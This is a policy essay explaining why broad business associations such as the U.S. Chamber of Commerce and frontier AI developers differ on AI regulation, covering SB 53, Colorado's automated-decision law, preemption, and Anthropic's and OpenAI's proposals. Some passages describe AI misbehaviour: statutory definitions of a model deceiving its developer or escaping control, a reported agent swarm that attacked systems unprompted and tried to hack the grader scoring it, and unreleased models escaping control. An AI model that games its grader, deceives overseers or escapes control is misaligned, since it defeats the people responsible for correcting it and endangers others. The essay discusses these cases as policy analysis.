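# Why broad business associations and frontier AI developers take different positions on AI rules

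## Who speaks for business on AI, and what the proposed rules would require

Four kinds of organisation speak for American business when legislators write rules for artificial intelligence. Broad business associations, such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, represent firms across the economy, while technology trade associations represent firms in that sector. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, lobby in their own names; they include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some adopters, companies that use other companies' AI in their products or operations, also lobby directly, but adopters more often act through an association. Since 2024 these groups have often wanted different things from lawmakers.

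The gap was unusually plain in 2026. In June Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that existing transparency laws were not enough and called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By mid-July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also published arguments for regulating frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the three men's prescriptions "remarkably similar" and noted that they appeared during weeks when Washington twice stepped in to restrict or delay access to such models. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies need to pace frontier development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, endorsed it within nine hours. The four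 men had endorsed a slower pace but had not jointly asked for a law, and Berkowitz doubted that they yet agreed on what "slow" means.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce took a very different position. Its *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* (2026), published in March, urged policymakers to "rely on existing laws and voluntary standards" against harms from AI such as fraud, and urged Congress to stop states from enacting sweeping AI laws. Where existing law leaves a gap, the Chamber wanted narrow legislation like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent. Washington was in no hurry to regulate AI either. Three days after Amodei's essay, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), written by Associated Press reporters, said the industry's warnings were "slamming into political intransigence".

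The same night, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", the process by which rules come to serve the companies they regulate. That charge deserves serious consideration, but the Chamber and the developers differ partly because they are often talking about different laws.

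### The four groups

The Chamber describes itself as the world's largest business federation. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote on its behalf that it represents the interests of more than three million businesses of all sizes, along with state and local chambers and industry associations. That figure is not a count of paying members, but it gives a fair idea of the constituency. Almost none of those firms will ever train a frontier model, and most encounter AI as customers.

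Technology trade associations have a narrower base. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and BSA come up most often in AI debates. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA's Matt Schruers was leading the industry's campaign for a single national AI rulebook in November 2026, after technology companies had lost that fight in the Senate and in Connecticut.

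Both kinds of association get most of their money from their members, so they have to keep a varied membership reasonably satisfied. A frontier developer answers to its own investors and pays for its own lobbying, so its chief executive can publish a long essay without consulting a committee.

Companies that adopt AI are the hardest group to hear from because they rarely comment on AI policy in general and tend to speak up when a rule affects their industry. In October 2026, business groups from technology, banking and other industries together pressed Colorado's attorney general to reconsider draft rules on automated decisions, Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

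A company can belong to several of these groups. Google builds frontier models, sells software to other businesses and, like any large employer, has to sort job applications. Large developers also pay dues to trade associations while lobbying separately, so an association's letter against a bill may be partly the work of a company whose chief executive has asked for similar rules. It therefore matters how an association settles its position when members disagree.

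### One product, two kinds of rule

Developer rules impose duties on whoever builds a powerful model, regardless of how it is later used. Use rules cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, and impose duties on both adopters and the companies that sell them the tools.

Suppose a bank in Denver wants an AI agent to answer its customers' messages. A frontier developer in California trains the underlying model and tests it for dangerous abilities before selling access to it. Developer rules apply at this stage, before the bank has signed anything. A software vendor may then build a banking product on the model, and the bank connects that product to its own records. Developer rules place no duty on the bank at this point, even if it trains the model a little further on its own transcripts, because that takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that would make it a frontier developer.

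A customer writes to the agent about a lost card. Colorado's law on automated decisions, a typical use rule, doesn't cover that exchange, because it exempts routine processes such as "customer service triage." A chatbot that only gives information is also exempt, provided that nobody intends it for important decisions about people and an acceptable-use policy forbids using its output for them. The next week the same customer asks for a loan, and the agent scores the application using the same model. If the score helps determine the outcome, the law applies in full.

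The Chamber makes much the same distinction in its own lobbying. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, told the New York City Council that its bills could cover customer service tools and other ordinary software that do not pose the risks of "frontier or high-impact AI systems". Tomkowitz wanted duties tied to clearly defined high-risk uses. The testimony also cited New York State's new RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier models, as a reason for the city to ask whether it needed its own bills. A business federation can fairly easily accept a law that binds perhaps a dozen companies, but a law about chatbots is harder for it to accept.

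### California's SB 53, the model for developer rules

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature (2025), and some developers also supported it. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws built around the same elements, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them.

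Whether SB 53 covers a company depends mainly on how much computation went into training its model. The threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs), or a one followed by twenty-six zeros, and later rounds of training count towards the total. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have decimals. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach the threshold. Training uses enormous numbers of these operations to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time until its outputs improve. The total is a rough measure of how much went into a model, and more computation has usually produced a more capable one.

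The measure is attractive because a company can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a proxy for danger, and the legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller developers behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

The second threshold is revenue. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year is a "large" frontier developer and carries most of the duties. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text, which requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework explains how the company decides that a model might be dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the weights from theft,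 whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from models that it uses only internally. The company must review the framework yearly and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only a basic transparency report, with details such as the release date and intended uses.

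All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines too narrowly to cover harms such as a biased loan decision. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

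Frontier developers of either size must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

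The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. A company may not punish these employees for reporting a well-founded warning of catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Engineers outside risk work have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

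Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and run to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter companies.

SB 53 sets no safety standard and gives no official the power to block a release, and these omissions matter as much to the later disputes as what the law requires. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. But a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty, which makes its voluntary commitments enforceable and gives it a reason to word them carefully. Critics want much more. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined consumer and AI safety organisations in a letter asking the Senate for government-set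 safety standards and compulsory independent audits.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's first attempt at a use rule, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which had passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, the date on which California's own rules for automated decisions also begin. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by x.AI, Musk's AI company, might delay the Colorado law, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date on 20 November. Musk fought a use rule in the spring and endorsed pacing frontier development in the autumn, and these positions do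 not contradict each other.

The replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, sets no threshold for computing power or revenue. It applies to any technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or essential public services. A landlord who subscribes to one tenant-screening tool is a "deployer", the statute's word for an adopter. A "developer" is anyone who builds or sells a system for such decisions, which can be a ten-person software firm. The term does not cover a frontier developer whose general-purpose model ends up inside the system without its knowledge.

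The law requires the Denver bank to tell applicants beforehand that it uses an automated tool. A prominent public notice is enough. If the bank refuses a loan, it has 30 days to explain in plain language how the tool contributed to the decision. The applicant can have wrong personal data corrected and can ask a trained person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bank must keep records for three years. If the notice already required by federal credit law contains the same information, the bank does not have to send a second one.

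Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation before acting. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, but applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law. The court then divides fault between the tool's seller and the bank according to what each did, and neither can generally use a contract to shift the blame for its own conduct. The legislature set aside an extra $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

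The details of the rules matter more to Colorado lenders and other adopters than to frontier developers in San Francisco. Under the attorney general's October draft of the implementing rules, the state would presume that a tool influenced a decision if its output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objected that this would cover a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion independently. That is a fair point about the bank's loan officers, though the draft lets a company rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties.

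### Preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. This is called preemption, and Congress can use it in more than one way. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than the federal law does, or a floor, which is a national minimum that states may exceed. It can also bar states from regulating a subject for a time without imposing any federal duty instead. For the Denver bank, a federal ceiling on rules for automated lending could override Colorado's requirements for notices and human reviews, while a floor would leave them in place.

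SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it preempts city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It lets a developer report incidents under a federal scheme instead of the state's if California officials have designated the federal scheme as equivalent or stricter.

The business case for preemption is that differing state laws would fragment AI regulation. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, from January 2026, asked for a limited period of preemption while Congress works out a national framework. Its signatories pointed to the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures and argued that a few states could set the rules for everyone. When the White House published a national framework in March, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) praised it as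 a way to avoid a "50-state patchwork". In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies instead argued that Congress should set a strong floor and leave states free to go further, since otherwise weaker federal laws would replace strong state ones.

Both sides have a point about the present situation, because there is no comprehensive federal statute and only the states are writing detailed rules. Congress could also treat developer rules and use rules differently. It could preempt state frontier laws and leave Colorado's lending rules alone, or do the reverse, so a company's view of a federal bill may depend more on which state laws it preempts than on the duties it imposes. Congress was weighing a federal floor at the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported.

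## What broad business associations argue

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants one short federal AI law instead of many state laws. It argues that AI is a general-purpose tool and that the law should deal with how people use it. Most harmful uses are already illegal, it says, so legislators should look for gaps in existing law before writing anything new. The argument is strong for the kinds of AI that most Chamber members use.

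### Existing law first

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to Virginia's governor asking for a veto of an AI bill, arguing that lawmakers should rely on existing laws first and adopt new risk-based regulations only if those laws do not adequately address a potential harm. The Chamber complained that the legislature had not checked whether state law, including the Virginia Human Rights Act, already applied to the harms that worried the bill's supporters.

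Lending shows the appeal of relying on existing laws that apply to any technology. A bank that turns down applicants because of their race breaks federal law whether a loan officer, a spreadsheet or an AI agent screens them. A second definition of discrimination, written only for AI, would give the bank more to comply with and might contradict the first. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a policy research centre, similarly told the White House that technology-neutral statutes already address most harms involving AI.

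Where existing law falls short, the Chamber wants new rules to depend on how AI is used. Marty Durbin (2026), who testified for the Chamber before a House subcommittee on 30 June, wrote that a tool for routine business analytics should not face the same rules as one that helps make decisions about health care, housing or employment. This is a good argument against regulating ordinary models themselves, because a single rule for the Denver bank's model would be too strict for answering questions about lost cards or too lax for scoring loans. Durbin did support some binding law, asking Congress to pass the SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill that would let consumers opt out of certain AI-driven decisions.

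He also preferred voluntary standards to detailed mandates, which in his view "lock in today's assumptions". A standards body can usually revise a document faster than an agency can rewrite a regulation, and much faster than Congress can amend a statute. The previous October, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which federal rules were holding AI back, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed many outdated ones. Federal guidance on banks' statistical models requires extensive documentation even for low-risk AI tools. A Food and Drug Administration rule from the late 1990s still governs electronic records, and another requires paper copies of medication guides.

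But the same reply weakens the argument from existing law. Federal credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit, and the Chamber asked for a safe harbor because complex AI models often cannot produce easily interpretable reasons. It also wanted discrimination claims involving AI models to require proof of intent, not just unequal results, which it said can have harmless causes. Someone can consistently believe that a law covers a harm and is clumsily worded, but these changes could weaken the protection that existing law gives loan applicants. An applicant who had to prove that a statistical model, or the people behind it, intended to discriminate would often lose.

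The Chamber's support for voluntary standards has limits too. It asked the White House to end AI companies' 2023 voluntary commitments to the Biden administration because their status had become unclear. Those commitments included testing models before release. The Chamber also wanted changes to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI risk framework, noting that state legislators increasingly cite it as a baseline. Voluntary standards bind only the companies that choose to follow them. In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies said that the leading laboratories' newer transparency commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them."

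Finally, the Chamber argues for a single national rule, saying that differing state laws hurt small firms most. A small retailer that sells in ten states cannot hire a lawyer for each of them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws and asked Congress to make a federal framework permanent, though it accepts some state regulation, for example of insurance. The argument is persuasive for rules on how AI is used, which can reach almost any business. It is much weaker against SB 53, because frontier developers have large legal departments.

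### AI as something members buy

Few of the Chamber's members build AI. By the Chamber's count, nearly 60 per cent of small businesses were using generative AI by 2025. Almost all of them buy it or use a free version.

Colorado's law applies directly to a company that manages forty apartments and screens tenants with an AI tool, so someone there has to learn and follow the rules. SB 53 can affect the company only by raising the price of AI products or delaying their release. If frontier rules prevented a disaster, the company would benefit, but no more than everyone else, so it has little reason to pay an association to lobby for them. Open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, matter to such a company because they offer an alternative to the large developers' products. Durbin praised a House bill to promote American open-source models.

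The Chamber's membership probably explains its priorities better than it explains each of its positions. Its habit of opposing regulation may also matter. When the Chamber called for risk-based AI regulation in March 2023, Insurance Journal (2023) described the call as a departure from its "typical anti-regulatory stance." Three years later Durbin still cited that work as the Chamber's policy roadmap, so the Chamber has not dropped the idea of regulating AI, though it now insists more strongly that existing law should come first.

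### Fraud, and a model that never leaves the company

The Chamber's 2026 priorities use fraud as an example, and it fits the argument from existing law well. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write thousands of messages that appear to come from the Denver bank, and collects passwords from the customers who reply. Federal law against wire fraud covers this, and prosecutors do not have to show who or what wrote the messages. AI may make fraud cheaper and more common, but that is mainly a reason to hire more investigators.

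It is harder to decide what the law should do about the company that supplied the chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) faced a similar question with Rytr, whose AI writing tool had legitimate uses but could also produce fake customer reviews. The commission found that providing the tool was an unfair business practice. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, told the White House that the FTC should modify or set aside that ruling, because the same theory could make companies liable for frauds they neither knew about nor designed their tools for. That worry is reasonable, but existing law covers AI suppliers in such cases only if agencies interpret it broadly, which business groups do not always want.

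Existing law works much less well for a dangerous model that its developer never sells. Suppose a frontier developer trains a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems and uses it only internally, to write code and run experiments. Consumer protection law barely applies, since there is no customer and no advertisement. If the model gets out of its test environment and damages a hospital's network, the hospital can sue for negligence. Prosecutors can look for someone who intended a crime, but they may not find anyone. Both responses come after the damage, and neither negligence law nor consumer protection law requires the company to tell an official beforehand what the model can do.

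SB 53 covers models used internally. A large developer must address internal use in its published framework and send the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments. The law on internal models is therefore mostly recent state law, and Congress could remove it by passing the preemption the Chamber wants without writing an equivalent duty into the federal statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies are advocates, but they described a real gap when they told the Senate that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control. They asked for models to be examined before internal as well as public deployment.

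The Chamber's own principles leave some room for a rule on models used only by their developers. Durbin accepted that targeted safeguards may be appropriate when new harms arise from "the development and deployment of AI" and current law has no remedy. Such a model seems to meet the second condition. The first is a problem if it means waiting for harm to occur. Durbin's example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, came after people had been harmed, so legislators could study real cases of fake intimate images before they wrote it. SB 53 concerns catastrophes, and legislators shouldn't wait for one to happen before they act. Durbin's focus on intended use doesn't address the risk either, since the danger comes from what the model can do, whatever its developer intends.

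A defender of the Chamber could answer that rules written before any disaster depend on guesses about a fast-changing technology, and that those guesses go out of date quickly. This is a serious objection to a law that prescribes particular tests, but a weaker one to SB 53, which lets each developer write and revise its own framework.

### What the Chamber has said about frontier models

The Chamber has said little about frontier models or catastrophic risk. Its 2026 priorities mention neither, though they do warn agencies against "misapplying" national security laws to regulate unrelated domestic issues. Durbin ended his testimony with ten recommendations, none of them about either subject. Twenty-six days before he testified, two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, had released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey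 and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft would preempt certain state AI laws and require outside audits of frontier developers. Durbin asked for a national framework but did not comment on this draft.

The Chamber came closest to the subject in its October 2025 reply to the White House, where it criticised foreign rules that apply above a certain computing capacity or model size as discriminatory, because they fall mostly on American companies. SB 53 uses a similar threshold, but the Chamber's point was about trade, not whether computing power is a sensible measure of danger. It had addressed a frontier bill directly in August 2024. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, "premature" and a duplicate of federal efforts. The complaint about duplication looks weaker now, because Congress has still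 not passed a comprehensive AI law.

Tomkowitz's comments to the New York City Council are the most detailed recent evidence of what the Chamber might accept. He opposed a bill that would require outside validation before a company could sell or deploy an AI system, because the requirement could work as a system of advance approval. He instead suggested risk assessments and documentation for clearly defined high-risk applications. He supported making AI incidents more transparent if companies have time to check the facts. He also supported protecting employees and contractors who report public safety concerns in good faith, a broader group of workers than SB 53 protects.

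These preferences are close to SB 53, which also does not require advance approval. However, Tomkowitz was discussing city bills that cover ordinary software, and the Chamber has not made this comparison.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce does not appear to have taken a public position on binding frontier rules since September 2026, when the heads of the leading developers endorsed a slower pace. In November, its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected outside experts' opinions on whether competitors may lawfully cooperate on safety but did not state a Chamber position. The Chamber may have a practical reason to keep quiet. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to combine preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The Chamber has asked for preemption for years, but Tomkowitz's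 objection to advance approval suggests that it would dislike the blocking power. It has not said whether it would accept preemption and the blocking power together.

### Other business associations

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) has had to be more specific because the main frontier AI bills of 2024 and 2025 were in its own state's legislature. In a coalition letter seeking a veto of SB 1047, CalChamber (2024) called regulatory efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but objected to what it saw as demands for impossible guarantees, to liability regardless of fault, and to requirements that developers be able to shut a model down completely. After the veto, its president, Jennifer Barrera, again called safety efforts critical and said she expected work on new standards the next year (CalChamber, 2024). CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation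 of AI* (2025) endorsed "reasonable safeguards" and again objected that SB 1047 would have made developers guarantee that certain harms would never happen.

CalChamber accepted the purpose of a frontier law, while the U.S. Chamber mostly argued that it was too early for one. The difference may be small in practice, because both organisations wanted a veto, and it is easy to be polite about a bill's aims in a letter asking for one. Two regional business groups, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, also asked for the veto in a joint letter, according to *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) from Chamber of Progress, the technology trade association that announced the letter.

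Business Roundtable, whose members are chief executives of large companies in nearly every sector, differs more clearly from the Chamber on frontier models. In its reply to the White House, it supported most of the Chamber's programme, including broad preemption and rules for uses instead of models. But it also wrote that the government should encourage "targeted transparency and accountability requirements" for frontier models, such as disclosure of test results, safety and security frameworks, and model cards (short documents that describe what a model is for and how it performed in testing). It gave a commercial reason, that frontier models are hard to understand and customers will adopt AI more readily if they trust it, and did not mention catastrophic risk.

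Those items overlap heavily with SB 53, but the Roundtable cited SB 53 as an example of the state laws that complicate business across the country. These positions are consistent if it wants similar duties in federal law rather than California law, although "encourage" leaves it unclear whether it would make them compulsory. The Roundtable would also drop one of SB 53's main features, which is that most of its duties fall on large developers. It wants rules to apply to companies of every size, so that a growing firm does not suddenly face new duties. It also wanted the government to maintain, build on and refine the NIST framework over time, whereas the Chamber was more worried about states relying on it.

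Large buyers of AI have an interest in this kind of disclosure. A bank choosing a model benefits from knowing how the developer tested it, and the developer bears most of the cost. Smaller buyers could benefit too, if a software vendor or trade publication read the documents for them. An association of AI buyers therefore has some reason to support transparency rules for frontier developers, even if none of its members expects a catastrophe.

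## What frontier developers argue, and where they disagree with one another

Several frontier developers want rules on the models themselves because they think a catastrophe is possible. But the developers disagree with one another more than the quick endorsements of Dario Amodei's September essay suggested. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for binding federal safety duties on the few companies that build the most capable models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a testing body that the industry would probably fund, while Elon Musk wants rival companies to inspect one another's models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks each company can keep its own models safe.

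### The case for binding rules

Developers who want rules usually start from the claim that no company can slow down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the progress that comes from automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of that progress.

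Suppose two developers each have a new model nearly ready, and each would like six more months to study it. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other. If only one waits, its rival sells the better model for half a year and spends the proceeds on chips for the next one. Each company therefore does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, even though both might prefer that both wait. A law that makes both wait solves the problem. It also removes a legal risk, because competitors who privately agree to delay products may be breaking antitrust law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

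The argument that no company can slow down alone is stronger for a long slowdown than for a single delay. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe, "as we have done before". A company that holds back one faulty model loses some months of sales and may save its reputation, but if it moves more slowly for years, it could lose its place among the leaders. A company that is well ahead also has some room to slow down alone, and Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

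Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". A company can rewrite a promise it wrote itself, and it is most tempted to do so when a competitor is less careful. That is plausible, but Lehane gave no example of competition weakening such a promise, so the argument rests more on incentives than on past cases.

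Amodei's account of voluntary action is more hopeful. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few recruits had done so, he wrote, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, liked the idea but pointed out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may praise a practice partly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits. Amodei regards competition over safety as a counterweight to commercial pressure but still wants laws.

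The developers' most distinctive argument is that the worst risks come from the model itself, before anyone puts it to a particular use. Amodei's main example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was similarly misaligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

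Colorado's law on automated decisions would not have covered such an incident, because nobody was refused a loan or a job. A developer's stated purpose for a model also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its June proposals, reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in every major operating system and browser. Defenders can use that ability to repair software and attackers can use it to break in, and a thief who copies the model's weights gets the ability without the developer's safeguards. This is a good answer to the Chamber's view that laws should be based on how AI is used, but only for a few kinds of harm. It doesn't justify regulating a general-purpose model because a bank might use it to make biased lending decisions.

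### Anthropic's proposal

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, and Amodei explained in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, why the company now wanted more than transparency. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, hoping the evidence would help legislators write better rules later. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft.

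The framework would apply only to developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOPs to train, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. They must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The spending test would cover a laboratory that spends heavily but sells almost nothing. SB 53 places only light duties on such a laboratory. But a developer below both financial thresholds would have no duties, however much computation it used, whereas SB 53 requires even small frontier developers to publish a basic report. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that legislators may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

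The plan concentrates on four risks: AI that helps people make biological weapons, AI that helps them attack computer systems, AI that escapes human control, and AI that automates research. The last is included mainly because it could speed up or amplify the other three. Developers would have to test for all four and publish a summary of the results. They would also have to follow a published safety framework that names the officer responsible for it, certify their compliance every year, and publish a risk report at least every six months. The reports would have to cover any model used inside the company that is substantially riskier than those it sells. Developers could redact trade secrets and details that would compromise security. Anthropic says a reader of the public version should still be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as from all the company's information,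 which is a demanding standard.

Each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one qualified outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models, and publish a review that states any disagreement with the report's main claims. The developer could protect confidential information but generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing criticism.

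Anthropic recognises that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the better ones to developers at random, and that a common fund could pay them so they do not depend on the companies they examine. Eventually a government agency might evaluate developers itself.

The most contentious proposal is a way to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic thinks that governments should have one but offers a set of options, not a finished design. In its main version, an agency could act in four situations:

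- The developer has not completed or published the required documents and evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further covered models until it had corrected the problem, and in extreme cases restrict access to models already on sale. Anthropic also lists possible safeguards against abuse of these powers. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, with a faster procedure for imminent danger, and might be barred from acting on its own estimate of the risk. Under that last limit, the agency would depend heavily on evaluators, because it would have no grounds to intervene if a qualified evaluator with full access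 missed a danger that the developer had also missed.

Anthropic's plan is therefore less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. The FAA must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, but Anthropic's plan would let developers release models without waiting for approval. The agency would step in only if it found one of the four problems. Tomkowitz objected on the Chamber's behalf that compulsory validation could turn into a system of advance approval, but that objection applies more to Amodei's analogy than to the plan. Even so, the plan goes well beyond SB 53, which gives no one the power to block a model and caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic wants penalties that rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue.

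Anthropic wrote in June that Congress should not preempt state law unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework. Even then, preemption should cover only the functions that the federal law takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. States would keep their other powers, and following federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. By November Amodei was putting more emphasis on what states could add, writing in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". Anthropic accepts the possibility of preemption, but in a far narrower form than the single national rule that the Chamber wants.

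### OpenAI and "reverse federalism"

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published about a week before Amodei's call for binding regulation became news, proposes a national framework in federal law, based on what the state frontier laws already have in common. It also calls for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and a government-wide plan to prepare for threats to national security and public safety.

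*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, July 2026) explains the method that OpenAI calls reverse federalism. States pass similar frontier laws, and once enough large states have done so, developers in effect face a national standard. Congress can then write that standard into federal law. Lehane wrote that the state laws should all require published safety frameworks and risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. By Lehane's account, California supplied the disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent verification.

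Lehane shares the Chamber's dislike of a "patchwork" of state laws, and in July he warned that "chaos at the state level" would hurt safety as well as business. But the Chamber wants Congress to override state laws, while OpenAI wants the states to agree on rules first so that Congress can copy them. Nobody can make a state follow the pattern, however. If another large state passed something much stricter, OpenAI could lobby against it but would have to comply unless Congress or a court intervened. Lehane doesn't mention preemption in either of his posts, so he leaves open what should happen to a stricter state law once Congress has acted.

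In July, Lehane wanted states to stay out of national security decisions and highly technical reviews. He said federal experts could handle these better because they have more resources and access to classified systems. CAISI therefore matters a great deal to OpenAI. Lehane wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced models and CAISI to give it the lasting capacity to do so. He wants this testing to prevent harm rather than assign blame afterwards. Anthropic would start with independent evaluators because it thinks officials cannot yet do the whole job. Both companies want independent evaluation and a stronger government role, but they differ in how much they would rely on each.

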